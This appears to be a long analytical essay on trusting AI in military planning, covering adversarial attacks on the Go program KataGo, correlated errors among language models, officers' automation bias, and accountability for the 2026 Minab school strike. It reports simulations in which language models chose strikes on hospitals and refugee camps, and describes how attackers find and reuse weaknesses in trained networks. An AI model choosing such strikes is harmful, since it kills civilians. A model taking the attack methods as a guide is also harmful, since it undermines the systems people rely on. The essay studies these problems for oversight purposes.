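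The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained the attacker again. It then learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it surrounded and captured. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker was so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

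KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against old attackers and newly trained ones.

| Defence | Wins for old attackers | Wins for new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to the training | 0% | 92% |
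| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 90% for one attacker, 81% for another |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The defences helped. Attackers needed more computing power to beat the retrained programs, and after the nine rounds, letting the program search much further ahead cut the better attacker's win rate from 90 to 42 per cent. But each defence worked mainly against attacks that already existed. The new attackers still used rings, but of different sizes and with different stones inside. A person who understands the trick can recognise these variations and handle them easily, so the programs evidently had not learned the general idea.

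The pattern also appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar test on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks on the network's main weakness by 96 per cent, but a new attacker then found another weakness.

The 3/n rule applies only when trials are drawn from the same conditions as later use. Suppose a planning system has a fatal weakness that arises by chance in one situation out of 10,000. A series of 300 trials would miss it 97 per cent of the time, which would hardly matter in ordinary use. But an enemy who found the weakness would create that situation as often as possible, and the failure rate could rise from 0.01 per cent to nearly 100. The system would be unchanged, but its record would no longer help predict how it would perform in the next battle.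 Drugs generally face no opponent that searches for ways to defeat them. Bacteria come closer, since they evolve resistance, so doctors do not rely on old trials of an antibiotic.

An enemy in war would find this harder than the researchers did, because he usually could not play thousands of practice games against the army's system. Secrecy therefore protects the system, but perhaps not completely. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists Defense Llama, a planning model that Scale AI made by adapting Meta's Llama 3. Anyone can download Llama 3, so an enemy could practice against it and hope that Defense Llama has the same weaknesses.

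Enemies study human commanders for weaknesses too, but a general who falls for a trick can quickly warn her colleagues. The same trick will keep working on a trained network, in every headquarters that uses the same version, until someone retrains it. An army can reduce the danger by paying skilled attackers to look for weaknesses before the enemy does. Surviving a year of determined attack would be much better evidence than a year of ordinary exercises, though the Go results suggest that it would not be conclusive.

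### When several systems agree

Hill and Blair's supporters would give one problem to several independently built systems and trust a plan more if they agreed. How much more depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems each wrongly approve a bad plan 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

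Now suppose that half of each system's errors come from one shared cause, such as a false belief about the enemy that all three picked up from the same books. For 10 per cent of bad plans, this cause misleads all three at once. For the other 90 per cent, each system errs separately about 11 per cent of the time, which keeps its total at 20. The chance that all three approve a bad plan is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10 per cent

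If one in five plans that reach a commander is bad, and the systems approve every good one, she might think that a plan with three approvals has a 1 in 500 chance of being bad. The shared cause makes the actual chance about 1 in 40.

The errors of any two systems in this example have a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Real language models come close to this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better, and the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. Each of those three was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

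Some questions might be hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this by using weaker models to measure difficulty, and the correlation barely changed on their main set of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options.

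A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. A simulator's speed may likewise add little evidence, even if it allows thousands of runs. By the same calculation, 10,000 runs whose errors have a correlation of only 0.01 are equivalent to about 99 independent runs.

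An army could look for systems that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between leading models and weaker, openly available ones. A mix of eleven models from both groups was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and a majority vote of the eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. Human officers could be a better source of independent opinions if they form their views before seeing the machine's.

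Disagreement among models remains useful as a warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model. A staff that investigated each disagreement might recover some of the right answers that the vote missed, if it had the time.

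All these tests used short questions with known answers, so the correlations for war plans could be higher or lower. An enemy would have good reason to look for errors that the systems share. Wang and colleagues' attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it also won 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs. People who learned the ring trick used it to beat several more. If an enemy found a similar trick against planning systems, the systems' agreement would make the commander more confident in the mistake.

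### Proofs that no one has understood

Mathematicians can accept a machine's result without trusting its record. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether each line of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, someone writes the number as 2k, squares it to get 4k², and rewrites this as 2 × 2k², and the checker confirms each step. It does the same for a proof with a million lines, and rejects the whole proof if one line fails.

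The proofs of 2026 give little reason to trust machines on their record, because a checker can test each proof separately. If a system had produced a thousand false proofs, people could still accept its next one once it passed the check. Nobody has to understand the proof, though people must read the theorem's formal statement carefully, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. And no opponent can make the theorem false later by changing tactics.

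Some parts of a war plan allow similar checks. A program could confirm that the trucks have enough fuel, that two brigades don't need the same road at the same hour, and that no target is on the list of protected sites. These checks would work no matter how the plan came about. But no program could check how a rival will react to the plan.

### Making strategy verifiable

Felipe Csaszar, who studies business strategy at the University of Michigan, thinks people could extend verification much further. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate about companies, he argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. A system improves only if it gets feedback on how well it has done. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, but strategy has had no clear signal, and Csaszar considers this the main obstacle.

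Csaszar proposes three kinds of test. In the first, the system forecasts outcomes in cases it has not seen, such as how a share price will react to an announcement. In the second, experts compare plans by machines and people, and aim for machines that do better than the people. The third resembles an examination for a chief executive and covers knowledge, attitude to risk, and reasoning about causes. As early evidence, he cites a study in which experienced investors rated a language model's business plans above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme.

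A record of forecasts would transfer best to war. An army could ask its system hundreds of questions a year, such as whether a rival will call up reserves this month or whether a damaged port will reopen by Friday. If the system gives 200 events a 70 per cent chance each, about 140 should happen. Comparing its forecasts with what happened would show whether it predicts a rival's actions well in peacetime, before the rival starts trying to deceive it. But nobody can score its forecasts of what would have happened under the options a government rejected.

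Past crises could supply more test questions, but language models' training data includes how those crises ended. Teppo Felin, who argues against Csaszar in the same debate, describes a way around this. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on texts from before a chosen date, the earliest being 1913. Such a model could be tested on the crisis of July 1914 without hindsight. Its score would be little evidence of how a modern system would perform, though, because an army would want that system trained on everything written since.

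Expert ratings are less promising. The investors judged plans before anyone had tried them, so their scores measure only how good the plans looked. Officers who rated military plans this way would probably mark down the unusual ones, as the commentators did with move 37, and a system trained on their ratings would learn to propose the kinds of plans officers already like.

Felin, like Wilcox and Metcalf, objects that AI is backward-looking. He says a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have labeled Galileo's theory delusional. Many learned people in 1633 thought the same, and the proofs of 2026 count against the general claim. But the example shows a risk in testing machines against accepted opinion.

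Csaszar himself would keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak or ambiguous, as in most wartime strategy. His proposal would let armies trust machines with more of the forecasting and logistics behind a plan, but it would not yet give a commander enough evidence to approve a whole strategy she could not follow.

### Winning and lawful conduct

Even a long record covers only what the testers chose to score. London discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked people with asthma as safer than average. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Similarly, if an army always escorts its convoys heavily on a dangerous road, it loses few there, and a system with an excellent record of predicting losses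 might recommend the road for a convoy with no escort.

Harm to civilians would be the most serious thing for a score to omit, and COA-GPT's score omits it. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, copies of one model played six countries for fourteen turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of thirty. The list included strikes on five military targets, five purely civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five used by both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power plants.

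| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or shared target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test would therefore have made the models look more restrained than they were.

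These figures don't predict how a current military system would behave. Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall notes that the list of available actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged violence. But the benchmark did not score who won, and one that scored only victories would have produced none of the figures in the table. An army needs to test both whether a system wins and how it fights, and each test requires its own long series of trials. If Gemini had struck no civilian targets in its 30 simulations, that would have shown only that it does so in fewer than about 10 per cent of such simulations.

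Strikes on shared targets are harder to score. The models chose an average of 15 to 17 per simulation, but the count does not show how many would have been lawful. Under the laws of war, an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who approves the strike on the railway junction has to weigh the deaths of twelve workers against that advantage. The system's record may give her reason to expect some advantage, but she cannot tell how much without knowing what the strike is for.

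## Whether people exercise judgement over machine advice in practice

Patrols, second opinions and test records help only if the commander is willing to reject a plan because of them. Armed forces that keep a human in the loop assume she will be. Researchers have recently begun to test this assumption with soldiers and officers.

### What would count as judgement

Exercising judgement over machine advice takes more than pressing "approve". The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), says that a user needs training, time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and adequate information about the target, the system and the setting. The user also needs to be free to refuse. An officer whose superiors question every refusal but no approvals has little of that freedom, even if the system lets the officer reject its advice.

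An army that wants to know whether its officers exercise judgement over machine advice needs a record of which recommendations they refused, because the number of refusals alone is weak evidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. Officers who refused exactly those 20 would have a refusal rate of 2 per cent, but so would officers who refused 20 at random, and they would catch, on average, fewer than one of the bad ones.

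So the army has to know how often its officers accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. Psychologists call the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, algorithm aversion. A staff can reduce one mistake by making more of the other:

| Staff | Bad plans accepted | Good plans rejected |
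|---|---|---|
| Trusting (accepts 90% of bad plans, rejects 1% of good ones) | 18 of 20 | About 10 of 980 |
| Sceptical (accepts 20% of bad plans, rejects 30% of good ones) | 4 of 20 | 294 of 980 |

The sceptical staff stops 14 more bad plans but also 284 more good ones. It does better only if carrying out a bad plan does at least 20 times as much harm as stopping a good one. That could easily be true if the bad plan would bomb a hospital and stopping the good one would only delay a strike on a warehouse by a day. It is less likely for a ship under missile attack.

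### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer and then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the advice as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

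Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it. However, participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice questions, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials with the easier aircraft, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent when the advice was wrong.

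The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Relying more on an adviser with better evidence behind it is a good sign of judgement.

Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting good advice was the more common mistake. Those figures look too high. The advice was right about half the time, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, so they seem to have counted people whose first answer already matched the advice as rejecting it.

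The finding about wrong advice is sounder, but it may not apply to armies in general. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, which is rarely possible with advice on strategy.

### Approving a strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to test soldiers on a task closer to war. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence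 officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they judge well, because soldiers who trusted human intelligence too much would produce the same gap. Good judgement would mean approving sound recommendations and refusing unsound ones, regardless of the source.

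Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, did vary whether the machine was right. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. In some films the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in others a gun or a phone. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

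The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong, though with only 81 participants the study could have missed a modest effect. The cadets had learned beforehand that the labels might be inaccurate, and Dobos and colleagues suspect that some ignored them. Still, an army that buys such software to prevent mistakes would gain little from it if soldiers ignored it.

### Advice on strategy

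Evidence about higher-level decisions is thinner. In October 2023 Lushenko, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in a new AI technology used by the U.S. Army in nine versions of a war. The versions differed in nine respects, including precision, human control, civilian deaths and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. When civilian deaths were highest, it was 0.47.

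The officers trusted some AI systems more than others. But the survey gave them the number of civilians who would die and how much the system would help the mission, which a commander does not know when she has to decide. They also rated their trust without having to act on it. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve technologies they don't trust.

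The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, studied decisions by national leaders. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down.

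The participants behaved as people exercising judgement should, but the test was easy because they included AI experts, the assistant had no record of success to defer to, and nobody was waiting for a real order. One of the experts compared an AI adviser at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because others might hesitate to contradict it. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency with the most money would probably own the best system. If that were the Defense Department, diplomats might have to argue against machine advice based on another department's assumptions.

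Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team on a course for staff officers planned a Pacific campaign with help from a real system, Scale AI's Donovan. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed and built on its first answer. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised it was flawed thirty minutes into play, and even then one said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

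Psychologists call this anchoring, a tendency to stay close to whatever figure or idea comes first. A forceful colonel with a bad plan might have anchored the team as firmly, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a team without Donovan performed. The team did find the flaw, and only one player is known to have deferred to Donovan after it became clear. A newer model than Donovan's might have accounted for the resource limits, or it might have made a subtler mistake that took more than thirty minutes to find. The game shows that trained officers can defer to a machine despite evidence they have already seen, but not how often they do.

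### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the system also takes into account which weapons are available and presents a commander with options.

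The average for the first day is simple to work out:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

If 20 teams had shared the targets and worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had

20 × 86.4 seconds = 1,728 seconds, or about 29 minutes per target

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a review, and the number of teams is invented. Staffs can prepare files on airfields and barracks months before a war, so on the day they may only have to check that nothing has changed. One decision may also cover several targets. But a missile launcher that appeared at noon may have had far less review time than the average. These figures don't show how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target, including the school in Minab where a strike killed children. To establish that, investigators would need logs showing when each recommendation appeared, what the reviewer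 opened, and how many recommendations the reviewers refused.

Reports from Gaza show the risk of guessing how much judgement people exercise over machine advice. News reports described Israeli officers approving names from Lavender, a system that listed suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important judgement was the choice of that level, made before officers saw any names.

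Staff nevertheless face real time pressure. Before the Iran war, twenty people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the larger staff put ten hours of work into each target, the smaller one would have six minutes. Much of the saved work was presumably searching and copying, which a machine can do. But some of it may have been checking, and a staff of twenty has fewer people who might notice an error.

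Fast decisions leave the least time for the questions that are hardest to automate. War on the Rocks describes how British doctrine separates the legal adviser, who says whether a strike would be lawful, from the policy adviser, who says whether it would be wise. In one example, a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful, but he is in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, so someone has to decide whether killing him is worth more than the talks.

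Officers might review each target carefully and still not exercise judgement about the war. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require it, and in the past they often held back because they could not find or reach them all. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Officers could examine each one properly without anyone deciding that 18,000 strikes would serve the war's aim. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and the targeting systems do not address whether the strikes will bring victory. A commander therefore must be free to stop the whole campaign as well as to refuse a single strike.

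### When each mistake is likely

People are more likely to accept bad advice from a machine when its advice comes first, as in the War College game, when they cannot check its claims themselves, and when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 500 correct recommendations, an officer has little reason to check the next one carefully. This complicates Simpson's argument, because the record that justifies trusting a system also makes people less likely to catch its rare failures.

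People are more likely to reject machine advice when they can see the situation for themselves, when they have been warned about errors, and when many civilians may die. Stress can also contribute. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. People who reject good advice may also end up with worse plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports a U.S. Air Force experiment in which the best AI tool produced tactical courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military professionals.

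An opaque strategic plan combines conditions from both lists. The commander cannot check it with her own eyes and may know that the system is nearly always right, but the plan may look strange and put many lives at risk. She may well accept bad plans that look ordinary and reject good ones that look odd. Her army would then lose most of the surprising advice that Simpson values and still suffer from the machine's less obvious mistakes.

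### What might help

Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to think a problem through before they consult the machine. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the machine's advice, and the cadets seldom gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But no group saw the advice first, so nobody knows how much the order helped. The War College team had also begun without Donovan and still anchored on Donovan's plan. The organisers might have done better to make the team write its own plan, including the resources it needed, and compare it with Donovan's. Wilcox and Metcalf add that officers who find they no longer understand a plan should work without the tool until they do.

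Having to answer for a decision seems to make people check more. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a simulated flying task made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports requiring written reasons only indirectly, since the students did not have to justify each choice in writing. Officers could also paste in the machine's own explanation, which would defeat the purpose. That would be harder if they had to state on a form what they had checked and what would have changed their minds. An army should require reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because otherwise officers could avoid paperwork by agreeing with the machine.

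Slowing down every decision would give up much of the speed that armies buy these systems for, but slowing down a few would take little time from the rest. In the example of 20 teams and 1,000 targets, the teams have 480 hours between them. Spending two hours on each of the 50 most serious cases would use 100 hours and leave 24 minutes for each of the rest, instead of 29. No experiment described here tested this. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to catch a machine's errors, so the extra time would probably do the most good early, before a crew is waiting for the order. If the system chooses the 50 cases, it may class a clinic it has mistaken for a warehouse as routine, so the teams should add some randomly chosen cases to them.

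The evidence for training is the most encouraging, though none of it is conclusive. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the comparison group, even after the researchers adjusted for their knowledge of AI and their skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain this, but they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The Australian result suggests that a general warning that software makes mistakes can lead people to ignore it. Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to make models fail during training is more specific, because it would show officers where a system goes wrong and, by implication, where it does not.

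Military exercises could test whether officers exercise judgement over machine advice. Airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly plant 50 flawed recommendations among 1,000 sound ones, then count how many flawed ones its officers accepted and how many sound ones they rejected. The organisers would know whether each refusal was correct. But they could plant only flaws they understood, such as a campaign without enough fuel, so they would learn little about how officers handle a strategy whose weakness nobody can see.

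## Whether anyone can be held to account after a harmful strike

If officers accept a flawed recommendation and the wrong people die, holding anyone to account depends on what an inquiry can find out. The most important recent case is the strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran.

### The school in Minab

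Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government had still not publicly acknowledged this when the article appeared in September. In July, President Trump had said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

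Reports differ on the number of dead. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Days after the strike, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said it had killed 150 students, a figure Stewart and Ali could not confirm in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Later in March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). An Iranian-American journalist told the network that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any figure.

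The officials describe a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners fed that entry into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Nobody from the teams that check for civilian harm reviewed the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams, and Central Command, which carried out the attack, was down from ten such specialists to one.

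Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes the same account to Bloomberg, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

None of this shows that an AI model mistook a school for a base. The officials say some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though it isn't clear why they expected that. The same stale entry could have misled staff working on paper. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had put a Yugoslav supply office at the wrong address and the databases of protected sites did not show the embassy's new location. American diplomats explained the chain of errors to China about six weeks later,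 and the CIA eventually dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right, but if officers expected the software to catch old data and Palantir did not consider that its job, each side was relying on the other for a check that nobody made. Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude during the war, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026). Just Security reports that in February Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. Claude's presence in Maven does not show that it had any part in choosing the school.

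The Pentagon has released very little. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The military then delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but O'Connor found on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

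### What an inquiry would need to know

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who knew that the site was a school, and when? | The analyst's notes from 2019, and every change to the database entry |
| Did software rank the school as a target, or only display it? | The data that went into Maven, its output, and the exact version in use that day |
| What did the reviewers see, and for how long? | Time-stamped logs of the files and images they opened |
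| Who received a warning, and what did they do about it? | Messages between analysts, lawyers and commanders |
| Who approved the strike, and how many civilian deaths did they expect? | The signed approval and the estimate of civilian harm |
| Why did staff think Maven would catch old data? | Contracts, manuals and training material |
| Who set the pace and cut the checks? | Planning orders and staffing decisions |

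Only the second question concerns the inside of the software. Investigators could partly answer it without understanding the software, by rerunning the February version with the analyst's notes attached. If the school dropped off the list, the missing notes would be a cause of the error. If it stayed, the software had failed to use information that should have ruled the site out. They would need the old version because Palantir has since changed Maven. According to a person familiar with the matter, Maven now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

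An inquiry may not even be able to establish whether AI was involved in a strike. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a US government department was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, and answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI was used. Hehir campaigns for limits on such systems and reports the answer second-hand, but it is believable because Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, and an officer viewing the result may not know which parts came from a model.

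Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A force that cannot say which strikes used AI cannot compare their error rate with that of other strikes, so it also cannot show that AI protects civilians.

### Checking the target

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but states widely accept a duty to take feasible precautions as part of customary law, which binds everyone. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

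Opacity does little to excuse a failure at Minab, because someone could have checked a recent satellite image regardless of why Maven recommended the site. Time pressure is a weak excuse too, because the United States chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

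The duty to verify a target is harder to carry out when the target cannot be identified by sight. Suppose a neural network classifies a man as a fighter based on the pattern of his phone calls and journeys. A photograph will not show whether he is one, and an officer who cannot tell which calls led to that classification does not know what to verify. She might have to watch him for a week or decide not to strike.

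### Weighing the harm

Even if the target is military, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage expected from the strike. Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have expected after making sensible use of the information available to her, rather than by the result. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on a charge of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

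Planners who mistook the school for part of a naval base may have expected few or no civilian deaths. They would then have made their mistake earlier, when they identified the target, and could not have corrected it by carefully weighing the wrong facts.

Opacity matters most in cases like the earlier railway junction example, where the commander expects twelve workers to die. She can count the advantage she knows about, the loss of munitions traffic. If a reasonable commander would think that worth twelve lives, the strike is probably lawful, even if the system chose the junction for some other reason. But if the known advantage is too small, the system's good record should not make up the difference, because a high success rate is a reason to expect some benefit and the rule requires a concrete one. There is no settled case law on this, and a government could argue that a reasonable commander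 relies on good instruments.

Hehir raises a problem unrelated to opacity, which is that commanders weigh proportionality strike by strike. If an army makes 1,000 strikes in a day and expects each to kill three civilians, every strike might be lawful on its own, yet nobody would have weighed the 3,000 expected deaths together.

### Commanders and states

A superior can also be guilty of crimes that her subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, this applies to a military commander if three things are true:

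- she had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to
- she did not take all reasonable measures within her power to prevent the crimes, or to have them investigated

The United States and Iran do not belong to the court, though similar rules exist in customary law.

An opaque system makes this rule hard to use, because the rule requires a crime that the commander should have prevented. Legally, a machine cannot commit a crime, and an officer who reasonably relied on its advice usually hasn't committed one either, since most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness. Her general then escapes liability under this rule, however many people died. Even if there was a crime, the general could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

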